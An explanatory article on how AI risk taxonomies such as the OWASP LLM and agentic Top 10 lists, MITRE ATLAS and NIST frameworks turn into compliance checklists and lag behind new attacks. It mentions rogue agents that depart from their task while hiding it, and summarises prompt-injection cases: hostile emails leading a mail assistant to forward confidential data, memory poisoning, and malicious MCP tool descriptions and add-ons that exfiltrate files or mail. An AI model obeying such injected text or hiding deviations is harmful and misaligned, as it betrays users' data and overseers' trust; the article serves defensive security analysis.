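# How fixed published risk taxonomies lag behind and distort AI security practice

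## What are the published AI risk lists, and what were they made for?

An AI risk taxonomy is a published scheme that sorts the risks of AI systems into named categories. Security teams that build or buy AI systems use these taxonomies to decide what to test and to explain the results to managers, customers and auditors. A popular one is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks the risks of software built on large language models (LLMs) in order of importance. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that offers free guidance on software security, publishes the list and periodically replaces it with a new edition. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the latest edition in its first 48 hours.

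Suppose a software company sells an AI assistant that reads a user's mailbox and summarises new messages. A bank wants to buy it and asks the company to show that it is secure. The company sends back a table with a green row for each of the ten entries in the OWASP list. How much the bank learns from this depends on what green means. It could mean that the company has a written policy, that it ran a single automated test, or that skilled attackers spent a month on the assistant and failed to compromise it. What the bank learns also depends on the list, because the company could have taken its rows from several kinds of document, which were published for different purposes.

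### Four kinds of document

OWASP made its ranked list to raise awareness. It describes the initiative behind the list as an effort to identify, document and publicise the most critical risks, and OWASP (2026) names developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers as the intended readers. OWASP is neither a regulator nor a standards body. The testing-tool vendor Respan notes in *OWASP LLM Top 10* that OWASP's publications have no legal force of their own, though auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline.

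OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts through tools, such as email, code execution or payments. The software around the model typically calls it repeatedly, feeding earlier outputs into later calls, and the model may choose which tool to use next. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already written about models with too much freedom to act but felt it had to cover agent security in more depth. OWASP (2025) calls the list a "clear starting point" for people who build and defend such systems, but suppliers may present it as proof of security.

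MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It is meant for analysts who need to describe what an attacker does, step by step. Each technique has an identifier and a definition. For example, AML.T0051, *LLM Prompt Injection*, covers an adversary who writes malicious prompts to make a model ignore its original instructions and follow the adversary's. According to the entry, the injection can also give the adversary a foothold for later steps of an operation. ATLAS doesn't rank its techniques, so teams that use it have to decide for themselves which to prioritise.

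Governance frameworks deal with how an organisation runs its AI work. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and groups this work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST later added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to generative models and lists risk areas such as data privacy. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out a management system for AI. OWASP's *General controls* compares it to ISO 27001, the equivalent for information security, and points out that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover how to train models, trace data or keep track of model versions. The bank would learn something about the company's management from a certificate of conformity, but very little about how the mail assistant reacts to a hostile message.

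The EU AI Act is binding law. Providers of high-risk systems must run a quality management system that covers data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things. A system that screens job applicants is high-risk under the Act, while a mail summariser probably isn't. Writing as auditors in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) complain that such rules depend on someone who can break "accuracy" or "fairness" down into things to measure, but offer limited guidance on how to do it.

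### The entries of the two OWASP lists

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with the project, gives the order of the 2026 LLM list. The table puts that list beside the agentic list, matching entries only by number.

| No. | LLM Applications (2026) | Agentic Applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Prompt injection**: input makes the model act against its developer's intentions | **Agent goal hijack**: an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to achieve |
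| 2 | **Sensitive information disclosure**: confidential data gets out through an unauthorised channel | **Tool misuse**: the agent puts a legitimate tool to destructive use |
| 3 | **Excessive agency**: the model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | **Identity and privilege abuse**: leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its scope |
| 4 | **Supply chain**: tampering with third-party models, data or add-ons | **Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities**: poisoned components that the agent picks up while running |
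| 5 | **Data and model poisoning**: corrupt data or fine-tuning plants a flaw in the model | **Unexpected code execution**: the agent runs a command that hands the machine to an attacker |
| 6 | **Unbounded consumption**: cheap requests cause huge bills or an outage | **Memory and context poisoning**: planted data distorts the agent's later decisions |
| 7 | **Misinformation**: wrong but believable output that a person or program acts on | **Insecure inter-agent communication**: agents accept forged messages from one another |
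| 8 | **Hidden context exposure**: outsiders extract system prompts, tool descriptions or other hidden instructions | **Cascading failures**: one fault spreads and grows across connected agents |
| 9 | **Vector and embedding weaknesses**: flaws in the similarity search that selects what the model reads | **Human-agent trust exploitation**: persuasive explanations lead people to approve harmful actions |
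| 10 | **Improper output handling**: other software uses model output without checking it | **Rogue agents**: the agent departs from its task, sometimes while hiding the fact |

Prompt injection takes two forms. A user can type the hostile input, or an attacker can hide it in content that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. Respan explains that an old remedy from database security doesn't carry over because it depends on the database keeping commands separate from values. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents as one stream of tokens, and nothing in that stream enforces a boundary between text to obey and text only to read.

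Excessive agency is OWASP's name for harm made possible by giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, gives the example of an assistant much like the one the bank is considering. The assistant only needs to read mail, but the developer chose a mail extension that can also send it. An attacker emails the user a message whose text makes the model search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP suggests three fixes: an extension that can only read, a read-only permission at the mail service, and a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft. These fixes limit the damage an injection can do but don't prevent it.

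In the launch post for the agentic list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues link six of the ten entries to named real incidents. For goal hijacking, they cite EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts turned an AI assistant into a channel for stealing data, and for rogue agents, they cite what they call the "Replit meltdown". They name no incident in the post for identity abuse, forged messages between agents, cascading failures or exploited human trust.

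In the 2026 edition, OWASP explicitly separated its two lists. The LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, according to the security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and the agentic list applies once the model becomes an actor, with tools it can call, memory that lasts between sessions, and effects on other systems. To decide which list applies, Mend.io's own *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* suggests asking of every AI component whether it can call tools, whether it carries anything over between sessions, and what it can write to and what depends on that.

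The mail assistant could fall under either list. It calls a tool, which suggests the agentic list, but OWASP used almost the same assistant to illustrate excessive agency, an entry in the LLM list. That example predates the split between the lists, but excessive agency has stayed in the LLM list, where it rose to third and now has a cross-reference to the agentic list. OWASP advises reading both. By that advice, a supplier that sends ten green rows for a product that can act has covered only one of the two relevant lists.

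### Risk, mechanism, control and test

A row in a table of risks can group several different things without distinguishing them, as with leakage of personal data. The risk is the bad outcome, in which somebody sees personal data they have no right to see. A mechanism is a way that outcome can happen, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues record three for this risk. In "disclosure", personal data that someone entered into the model's context later reaches another party. In "memorization", the model reproduces personal data from its training set. "Cross-customer contamination" can occur where several customers share one system.

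A control is a measure that blocks a mechanism or limits the damage. Each control works only against particular mechanisms, which a list category can obscure. Removing names and addresses from training data works against memorization but does nothing to stop a mail assistant from leaking the emails it can read today. Separate data stores for each customer help against contamination, but the model can still recite its training data.

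A test exercises one mechanism under stated conditions and records the result. It is called red teaming when the tester plays the attacker with the owner's permission. Galdon Clavell and colleagues take their example from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, with results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4 now several generations old. The model had email addresses in its context, and the metric was the share of trials in which it disclosed them. The rate was 0% when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, 51% with one example and 84% with three. The Eticas method grades by the worst result, so the model received an E, the lowest grade. A company that had run only the first test could have marked this risk as under control in good faith.

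The same disclosure rate can also get a different severity score depending on how the data leaks. Eticas gives its worst score at a rate of 60% for data the user typed in, but at 30% for memorized training data. It reasons that users who typed in the data have some awareness of the exposure, while people whose details surfaced from the training set have none. Eticas has no test yet for cross-customer contamination and shows that slot as empty.

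### Mapping, coverage and assurance

A mapping is a table that assigns tests, controls or findings to the categories of a published list. The company's ten rows are an example. Publishers also map their lists to one another, and Invicti counts nine outside schemes in the appendix to the 2026 LLM list, including ATLAS, the NIST framework and the agentic Top 10. The appendix specifies the version of each scheme, which is sensible because identifiers can change meaning between editions. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the current one.

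Mappings between frameworks save work, though the fit varies. Galdon Clavell and colleagues link their personal-data entry to seven external frameworks and grade each link. The entry is an exact match for a category in IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a close match for the data privacy area in NIST's Generative AI Profile, and a narrow match for the article of the EU AI Act on confidentiality attacks. A single test result can then appear under seven headings without providing any more evidence.

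Coverage is the share of a list's categories for which some test or control exists, regardless of how good the test is. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated security requirement, for instance that no incoming message can make the assistant send mail. The bank asked for assurance but has only a coverage figure of ten out of ten. It would be coverage theater for the company to present that figure as assurance.

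The bank should be suspicious of some of those rows. Respan points out that a tester can probe some categories by talking to the assistant, but that supply chain and data poisoning require checking the build pipeline and where the data comes from. If the company tested only through the chat window, it has no basis for marking rows four and five green. Respan advises reporting such categories as untested and recording which edition the findings refer to.

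### At least 74 taxonomies

Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 AI risk taxonomies, a figure they take from Slattery and colleagues (2026). The taxonomies differ in size and in how they sort risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository holds over 1,700 risks, and AIR 2024 has 314 risk types drawn from regulations and company policies. IBM's atlas sorts risks by stage of an AI system's life, and a Chinese government framework sorts them by source.

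Buyers can't easily compare coverage scores based on different lists, because each list sets its own total. Suppose a second supplier answers the bank with Cisco's taxonomy, which has 40 attack techniques, and marks 30 of them green. The first supplier's ten out of ten looks better than 30 out of 40, but its product could easily be the less thoroughly tested one, and the bank can't tell from the two tables. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the same problem in auditing, where regulators can't readily compare the work of different auditors and clients can't judge how much an audit covers.

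Several organisations have responded by building a bigger scheme. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, argue that ATLAS, the OWASP lists and NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning each cover "only slices" of the problem. They compare the schemes on seven dimensions, rating ATLAS "no" and OWASP "partial" for systems with several agents and tools, and Cisco's own framework "yes" on all seven. Cisco sells AI security products and did the scoring itself, so the comparison is better evidence that the other schemes have gaps than that Cisco has filled them. Eticas also has a commercial interest, since it publishes the established part of its taxonomy for free but, apart from the worked example, reserves the severity thresholds for its own audits.

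Each of these papers responds to a surplus of partial taxonomies by adding another. It is possible to map one taxonomy to another, and Eticas maps its categories to 18 external frameworks. But 74 taxonomies make 2,701 possible pairs, and each mapping should be checked again whenever either taxonomy in the pair has a new edition.

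## How does a risk list become a compliance checklist?

OWASP can't make anyone follow its lists, but they become obligations when other organisations reuse them, usually for sensible reasons. A tool vendor wants a familiar label for its tests, a buyer wants one set of questions for all its suppliers, an auditor wants criteria, and a legislator wants a benchmark that somebody else maintains. But each reuse tends to drop some detail.

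Suppose the maker of the mail assistant tested it seriously. Its testers sent the assistant 200 emails containing hidden instructions, and three made it forward confidential messages to an outside address. The testers recorded the model version, the wording of the emails and the assistant's permissions at the time. With that record, the bank could decide whether three failures in 200 are tolerable and ask for the same test again after an update.

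### Advice that became a standard

The oldest OWASP Top 10, which ranks the risks of web applications, began as advice and is now close to an obligation. OWASP first published it in 2003, and OWASP (2013) said its goal was to raise awareness of some of the most critical risks. OWASP also suggests using it for training and as a starting point for tests. Andrew van der Stock, who wrote the 2007 edition, told Pivot Point Security (2020) that he had put a warning at the front: "This is not a standard; please don't use it as such". People used it as one anyway, and OWASP (2017) acknowledged that it had become the de facto standard for application security.

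Van der Stock compares the list to a rough map that shows newcomers where they are most likely to get mugged. A developer with no security training gains a lot from such a map. But this first step leaves out every risk outside the top ten, which is reasonable in a training document but bad in a definition of "secure".

By 2013, OWASP could name several organisations and standards that referred to the Top 10, including the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). PCI DSS sets compulsory security requirements for businesses that handle card payments, and auditors check that they are met. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) notes that organisations which break compulsory standards typically face consequences such as heavy fines. The reference in PCI DSS therefore brought a document meant to raise awareness into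 an audit system where failure could lead to fines.

OWASP eventually wrote guidance for people who were going to use its Top 10 as a standard regardless of its advice. It calls the list "the bare minimum and just a starting point" for that purpose. The list is difficult to use as a standard because its entries describe risks, some of which are hard to test for. Insecure design, an entry in the 2021 edition, is beyond the scope of most forms of testing. To assess another entry, logging and monitoring, an assessor has to interview a company's staff and look at how they responded to a sample of real incidents.

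OWASP's remedy was a second document, the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which it recommends to anyone who wants a standard. In a table of possible uses, OWASP rates the Top 10 as a bare minimum for penetration testing and as only sometimes appropriate for checking a software supply chain, and it recommends the ASVS for both. The industry still treated the Top 10, a shorter and better-known document meant for awareness, as the standard.

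### Mapping tables and test presets

Companies pay for a mapping because it lets them use the same evidence for several sets of requirements. *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act (proposed SB 24-205)*, from the training and toolkit vendor The Art of Service, breaks the Colorado law into 19 controls in five domains. It maps every control to equivalent requirements in other standards and identifies the evidence that can be reused. A company that has already gathered documents for one standard can then see which ones also apply to another.

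The vendor and its customer both benefit from this, and an honest mapping can save weeks of duplicated paperwork. But entries marked "equivalent" can require different things. The testers' record of 200 emails might support an entry on prompt injection in one scheme and a general duty to assess risks in another. The record would satisfy the general duty even if the assistant had failed 190 times, because the company would still have assessed the risk.

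Mappings also become outdated when laws change. The Colorado legislature has since passed a replacement for the law in this example, and the replacement no longer requires a risk-management programme. A supplier that built its evidence around the 19 controls would have to check which of them still match a requirement in the replacement.

Vendors can also build a list into a product as a preset, a set of tests that a customer runs under the list's name. The customer doesn't have to design an attack or know much about the risks. The vendor gets a selling point that buyers recognise, and may be tempted to extend the claim from "tests for some of these risks" to "covers the OWASP Top 10". OWASP discourages the wider claim for its web list as untrue, since no tool can comprehensively detect or test for all ten risks, and insecure design is again its example. It regards the ASVS as the only acceptable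 choice for tool vendors.

The same goes for the LLM list's entries on supply chain and data poisoning. A customer who runs a preset named after the whole list may think it tested both. How well the remaining tests represent their categories depends on the attacks the vendor chose.

### Questionnaires, audits and certificates

Once a list is familiar, buyers and public bodies can turn it into questions. NHS Digital, which ran national IT systems for the health service in England, did this with the web list in its guidance on data security assessments. In *OWASP top 10 vulnerabilities*, it calls the list a good starting point but tells organisations to talk to their web developers "to assure compliance". The list is an awareness document without precise requirements, so each organisation would have had to decide for itself what compliance meant.

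To its credit, NHS Digital also asked for a penetration test covering every web server or site, with a senior person overseeing the fixes, and warned that the list did not replace its own alerts about specific threats. An organisation that followed only the sentence about the Top 10 could have answered "yes" after a phone call, whereas following the whole guide would have produced test findings and repairs as evidence.

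AI suppliers often face questions about their general security before anyone asks about prompt injection. Customers commonly ask for a SOC 2 report, which gives an accounting firm's findings on a company's security controls. The compliance company Scytale drove an LED truck around New York Tech Week to warn startups that their next customer would ask for one (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals*). Scytale profits from that worry, so its campaign is weak evidence of how many deals fall through. But Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* also says that SOC 2 or ISO 27001 can decide which supplier wins a contract with a large company or government.

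A questionnaire is an easy way for a buyer to get comparable answers. A bank with 50 suppliers can compare their replies in a spreadsheet and focus on the ones that answered "no". The supplier can also prepare its answers once and send them to every customer. But a yes-or-no question about prompt injection doesn't let the supplier report the three successful attacks, so the bank sees the same "yes, tested" it would get from a supplier whose assistant had failed every time.

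A certificate condenses the evidence further. An auditor compares the company with a fixed set of criteria and vouches for the whole, often in a document the company can show to anyone. Fixed criteria let the auditor price the work in advance and know when it is finished. Insurers can use the result to screen applicants. According to *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026* (2026), some certifications may be a prerequisite for cybersecurity insurance, and they can also help a business defend itself if the FTC alleges that its data security is lax. So a company can have good commercial reasons to get certified even if it expects the process to find nothing.

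McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, held one-hour structured interviews with fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK, all from organisations that already used AI in core business processes. The participants included security staff, data analysts, a product designer and people in marketing and customer support. They described compliance processes that were largely about keeping documentation, with less attention to its quality.

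The incentives they described are more worrying. Bonuses often depended on company objectives such as getting a system certified, so employees had a personal reason to assess it favourably. Some external auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report for certifications such as ISO 27001. Two participants, both in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, reported financial pressure on auditors to sign off.

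Ten of the fifteen said they had to take third parties' compliance on blind faith, and some thought that even visiting a supplier's site couldn't confirm it. Three said that ISO standards were no longer sufficient and that AI systems needed to be assessed in real time using technology. Two of them worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity and the third in data analytics, so they probably saw the systems more closely than most of the group did.

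The study is small, and McCormack and colleagues recruited the participants through their own professional networks, so it can't establish how often auditors are lenient with the companies that pay them. Participants thought people could lie to get a certificate and had a reason to, but the study didn't measure how many do. The interviews also covered trustworthy AI in general, including fairness and transparency, not just security. Still, they offer a plausible explanation of why a certificate could provide little information about the system behind it even if nobody broke a rule.

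### Laws that name a framework

A list or framework gains most force when a legislature attaches a legal benefit to following it. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, describes renewed hopes that NIST's guidance could offer a quick fix for software liability, with companies satisfying their duty to take reasonable care by following it. Choi's example is a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they have appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. That framework is older than the AI Risk Management Framework and covers security in general.

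Relying on a framework appeals to legislatures because they don't have to write technical rules and can leave the updating to an expert body. Companies get a more predictable standard than "reasonable care". But the legal question becomes whether the company followed the framework, rather than what happened in the system, and the testers' 200 emails are relevant only if the framework makes them so.

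The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, enacted in June 2025 and in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, though licensing agencies can impose some sanctions. A violation that can't be cured carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

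A defendant can escape liability if it discovers the violation itself through feedback, through testing such as red teaming, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. As the act is worded, a defendant can rely on an internal review only if it "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI. A company that found the problem by red teaming doesn't appear to need such a framework.

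This defence is narrow, because the act isn't a general law on AI security. Complying with NIST's profile would protect the mail assistant's maker against some claims by the attorney general, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant can resist hidden instructions in emails. The act also doesn't name the OWASP lists. Even if they are widely recognised, they probably wouldn't qualify as a "risk management framework", because they rank risks without setting out how an organisation should run its work.

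Colorado passed a broader version and later repealed it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies that used high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. They also needed a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of recognised guidance, such as the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a programme consistent with the NIST framework was a way to demonstrate reasonable care.

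The Colorado bill also offered a defence to a company that found and cured its own violation, but the conditions were stricter than in Texas. The company had to comply with a framework no matter how it had found the problem, including by red teaming. It could comply with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, though either alone could inform its risk-management programme, or with another framework at least substantially equivalent to the law's own requirements. It had to prove to the attorney general that it met the defence's conditions.

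Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) names no AI framework. The legislature removed the risk-management programme, the annual impact assessments and the affirmative defences, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

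The new law focuses on what companies must tell people about automated decisions in areas such as employment and lending. Developers must keep records for at least three years, including version identifiers and logs of changes to the system. Some of this information is lost when a test result is marked only as a pass on a checklist. Complying with the new law is also no defence to breaking another one.

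The Texas clause refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST document, and Colorado's 2024 bill referred to the "latest version", though the bill cited ISO/IEC 42001 without a date or any such phrase. Referring to the newest version keeps the law from relying on an edition that NIST has replaced, but any delay at NIST carries over into the law. It also puts the burden of each change on companies. The Texas clause has no transition period, so a company that substantially complied with one version might have to reconsider its position as soon as NIST published the next.

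The EU AI Act takes the other approach. European standards bodies write harmonised standards, and the European Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. A high-risk system that conforms to one of these standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Each reference is to a specific edition, so a revised standard doesn't carry this presumption until the Commission lists the revision. This gives companies more certainty than the Texas wording, but it can add another delay after the standards body has finished its work.

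### Compliant and still insecure

These problems would matter little if compliance reliably produced security. Stevens and colleagues tested whether it does by assuming that an organisation followed a standard perfectly and looking for what could still go wrong. Their study, which ran from October 2017 to September 2018, did not concern AI, but it is useful here because it examined mature standards that auditors had used for years.

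Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, audited three American standards line by line: PCI DSS, the tax authority's rules for protecting federal tax information, and a standard for managing the security of systems in the electric grid. At least three researchers read each standard independently and noted every phrase that could lead to poor security if someone followed it to the letter. They discarded any issue they couldn't all agree on, which left 148.

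The 148 issues ranged from low to extremely high risk. The researchers sorted them by cause. Some requirements would lead directly to a data breach, some were impossible to enforce as written, some left out steps that a secure system needs, and some were so vague that two readers could interpret them differently. All three standards had poorly defined time windows and an unclear division of responsibility.

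Stevens and colleagues then took 49 of the issues to four outside experts, including a member of the PCI standards council and a co-author of the electric-grid framework. The experts confirmed 36, which meant they had seen the problem or its consequences in a real organisation. They thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere and rejected three. The experts worked in compliance and had little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own standards. But their confirmation rate can't be applied to the other 99 issues, because the researchers had prioritised the most serious issues when choosing the 49.

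All four experts had also seen auditors use the documents as line-by-line checklists. NIST has insisted that compliance programmes were never meant to use them this way, and OWASP has said much the same about its Top 10. Warnings in the documents evidently have little effect on auditors who need a list of items to check.

The researchers tried to report the problems but found no clear process for doing so, though they did get one change made to PCI DSS. The lack of a reporting channel is itself a serious weakness, because a flaw in a compulsory standard can affect everyone who obeys it, not just one company and its customers as a software flaw would.

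The best-known failure Stevens and colleagues describe is that of the American retailer Target. Auditors certified it as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, and it suffered a massive data breach that November. The researchers connect such cases to the habit of tidying up before an audit and neglecting security afterwards. But one breach doesn't show that the certificate was wrong when it was issued, or that Target would have been safer without the standard. The study as a whole has the same limit, because it found security problems that compliance leaves in place but didn't compare organisations that comply with organisations that don't.

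A recent case involves an AI supplier, though the evidence is thinner. LiteLLM makes an AI gateway, software that sits between applications and the models they use. It got security certifications with the help of Delve, a startup that uses AI agents to speed up evidence collection and report writing. TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'* reports that a whistleblower using the name DeepDelver accused Delve of faking evidence for compliance audits. It also reports that malware infected LiteLLM's open-source project after the company had used Delve.

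In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, has since announced that the company will redo its SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications with another compliance company, Vanta, and is looking for independent auditors to verify the result. The claims against Delve remain allegations, and malware can reach a company with a legitimate certificate. But the case does illustrate how little a certificate reveals about how it was obtained. LiteLLM's customers couldn't have told from the original certificates how anyone had gathered the evidence.

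### Why buyers still need a shared list

Having no common list could be worse. The bank would receive 50 security reports, each written differently and covering the risks its supplier had chosen to discuss. It couldn't compare them, and a supplier that had tested nothing could hide this with good writing. With a shared list, the bank can at least see which rows a supplier has left empty.

The interviews support this reply as much as they support the criticism. Eleven of McCormack and colleagues' fifteen participants complained of a lack of AI-specific standards, and eight said they lacked tools for assessing AI. Participants also expected companies to do the bare minimum that the law required. If they are right, removing that minimum wouldn't lead those companies to test more deeply, and many would do less.

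A company's security work doesn't have to end with a checklist. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Above and Beyond*, studied organisations in sectors such as electricity and healthcare, where compulsory compliance programmes set a minimum level of security. Those organisations added their own measures to fill the gaps they saw in the programmes. This extra work requires people who can recognise a gap, and a small AI startup that urgently needs a certificate to close a sale may not have them.

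The bank could keep the list and still recover most of the information lost between the guidance and the certificate. It would ask all its suppliers the same ten questions and request the test record behind each answer, starting with the risks that matter most for the product. For the mail assistant, the bank would then learn about the three successful attacks. Somebody at the bank would have to understand the record, and the supplier may reasonably hesitate to hand out working attacks on its own product. A large bank can pay for an expert and sign a confidentiality agreement, but a dental practice buying the same assistant probably can't, so the certificate may be the only evidence it ever sees.

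## How long does a list take to include a new kind of attack?

Even a bank that reads every test record its supplier sends learns only about the attacks somebody thought to test. Researchers keep demonstrating new attacks, and a supplier that works from a published list may not test for them until the list changes. The lag is the time it takes for OWASP or another publisher to add the attack to a list, for the makers of testing tools to write tests for it, and for the supplier to go through an audit that uses those tests.

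The steps don't have to happen in that order. A vendor can write a test the week after a demonstration, and a good red team will try an attack long before it appears on any list. But a company that buys a preset named after a list, and is then audited against the same list, will often wait for all three steps.

### Edition dates

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework |
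| 1 August 2023 | OWASP LLM list, version 1.0 |
| 18 October 2023 | OWASP LLM list, version 1.1 |
| December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| July 2024 | NIST Generative AI Profile |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force |
| 18 November 2024 | OWASP LLM list, 2025 edition |
| October 2025 | MITRE ATLAS, first large set of agent techniques |
| November 2025 | MITRE ATLAS, version 5.1.0 |
| December 2025 | OWASP agentic list |
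| February 2026 | MITRE ATLAS, version 5.4.0 |
| 3 August 2026 | OWASP LLM list, 2026 edition |

OWASP started fast, producing a draft of its LLM Top 10, version 0.5, five weeks after announcing the project (OWASP, 2023). Soon after version 1.0, it dealt with 35 suggestions from the community and published version 1.1 with new examples and clearer definitions, according to OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023).

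The next edition took longer than planned. Project lead Steve Wilson expected drafts in spring 2024 and perhaps a new version that summer, according to malware.news' *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*. It came out in November, 475 days after version 1.0. The 2026 edition took another 623 days, or about 20 months. In July 2026, the current list was still the one from November 2024, which OWASP had named "2025" after the coming year.

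Even people looking for the new edition could miss it. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an overview for the Taiwanese technology site iThome, reports that OWASP's landing page for the list described the 2025 edition as the latest on 5 August 2026. OWASP's resources page already offered the 2026 edition, dated 3 August, with a cover image dated 4 August. Eric found it by accident while looking into something else. A week later the landing page still hadn't changed, and OWASP had replaced the publication date in the PDF with a note that the date was pending.

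This was probably an ordinary website handover, and a delay of days is trivial next to 20 months. But anyone who filled in a table from OWASP's own landing page that week would have used numbers and ranks that OWASP had just replaced.

MITRE updates ATLAS in smaller steps. According to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, MITRE added 14 agent techniques in October 2025, with further releases in November and February. The October additions listed in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) include stealing data through an agent's tools and taking credentials from its configuration. MITRE also records in the ATLAS data file when it created and last modified each entry, so a team can see how old a particular entry is, which the date of a whole edition doesn't show. For example, MITRE created the entry for initial access in January 2022 and last changed it in April 2025.

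Even with more frequent releases, there is still a delay between when an attack becomes public and when a list includes it. The security company Zenity, which worked with MITRE on the agent techniques, had already presented its findings at conferences such as Black Hat and collected attack techniques in an open-source matrix. Defenders who followed the conferences could have learned about some of this work before it reached ATLAS.

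### Five attacks and their listing dates

Prompt injection became widely known in September 2022, when the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that a user could make GPT-3 ignore the developer's instructions by typing new ones. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated injection through content that the model retrieves. In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used hidden instructions to plant false memories in ChatGPT that could affect later conversations.

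Attackers can also attack an agent through its tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced. The model reads a description of each tool to learn what it does. In April 2025, the company Invariant Labs got a coding agent to hand over the user's private files by hiding instructions in the description of a tool for adding numbers. In September 2025, another company, Koi Security, reported an add-on whose own code was malicious. It let agents send email through a service called Postmark and secretly copied every message to an outside address.

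The table counts the months from each demonstration to a matching entry in one of OWASP's two ranked lists.

| Attack | First public demonstration | Entry in an OWASP ranked list | Months | Older category that already covered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection by the user | September 2022 | August 2023, prompt injection | 11 | None, because OWASP had no LLM list |
| Injection through retrieved content | February 2023 | August 2023, prompt injection | 6 | None, for the same reason |
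| Poisoning of an agent's memory | May 2024 | December 2025, memory and context poisoning | 19 | Prompt injection |
| Malicious tool descriptions | April 2025 | December 2025, agentic supply chain | 8 | Prompt injection, supply chain |
| Malicious agent add-ons | September 2025 | December 2025, agentic supply chain | 3 | Supply chain |

The average lag is just over nine months and the median is eight. Five attacks are far too few to estimate a typical lag, and the figures depend on which document counts as the list. OWASP released a separate taxonomy of threats to agents in February 2025, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, and it already included memory poisoning. Using that release date shortens the lag for memory poisoning from 19 months to nine. But according to the unofficial guide *MITRE ATLAS*, ATLAS added a specific technique for publishing poisoned agent tools in February 2026,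 five months after the Postmark add-on and two months after OWASP's broader entry.

The three most recent attacks were also listed sooner because OWASP happened to launch a new list in December 2025. If it had kept only the LLM list, they would not have been included until August 2026, a delay of 27 months for memory poisoning, 16 for malicious tool descriptions and 11 for malicious add-ons.

OWASP's 2025 edition dropped its separate entry on plugins shortly before connecting models to outside tools became much more common. The entry, called "insecure plugin design" in the 2023 list, covered add-ons with unsafe inputs and weak access control. The new edition came out on 18 November 2024, and Anthropic released MCP, a protocol for connecting models to tools, a week later. The supply chain and excessive agency entries still applied, but the list no longer had an entry specifically about tools.

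### The average wait for the next edition

If new attacks appear evenly over time, the publishing schedule alone delays their inclusion by half the interval between editions, on average. With a new edition every 20 months, waits range from almost nothing to nearly 20 months, and the average is 10 months.

OWASP's actual intervals were about 15.6 and 20.5 months. More attacks fall into a long interval than a short one, so the calculation has to give the longer interval more weight:

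average wait = (15.6² + 20.5²) / (2 × (15.6 + 20.5)) ≈ 9.2 months

The editors also need time to write, review and lay out the document. Wilson's plan allowed roughly three months between drafts and publication. If the editors accept nothing new in that time, the wait for every attack grows by three months. With a 20-month interval, the average wait rises to 13 months. The wait ranges from three months for an attack that appears just before the deadline to 23 months for one that appears just after it.

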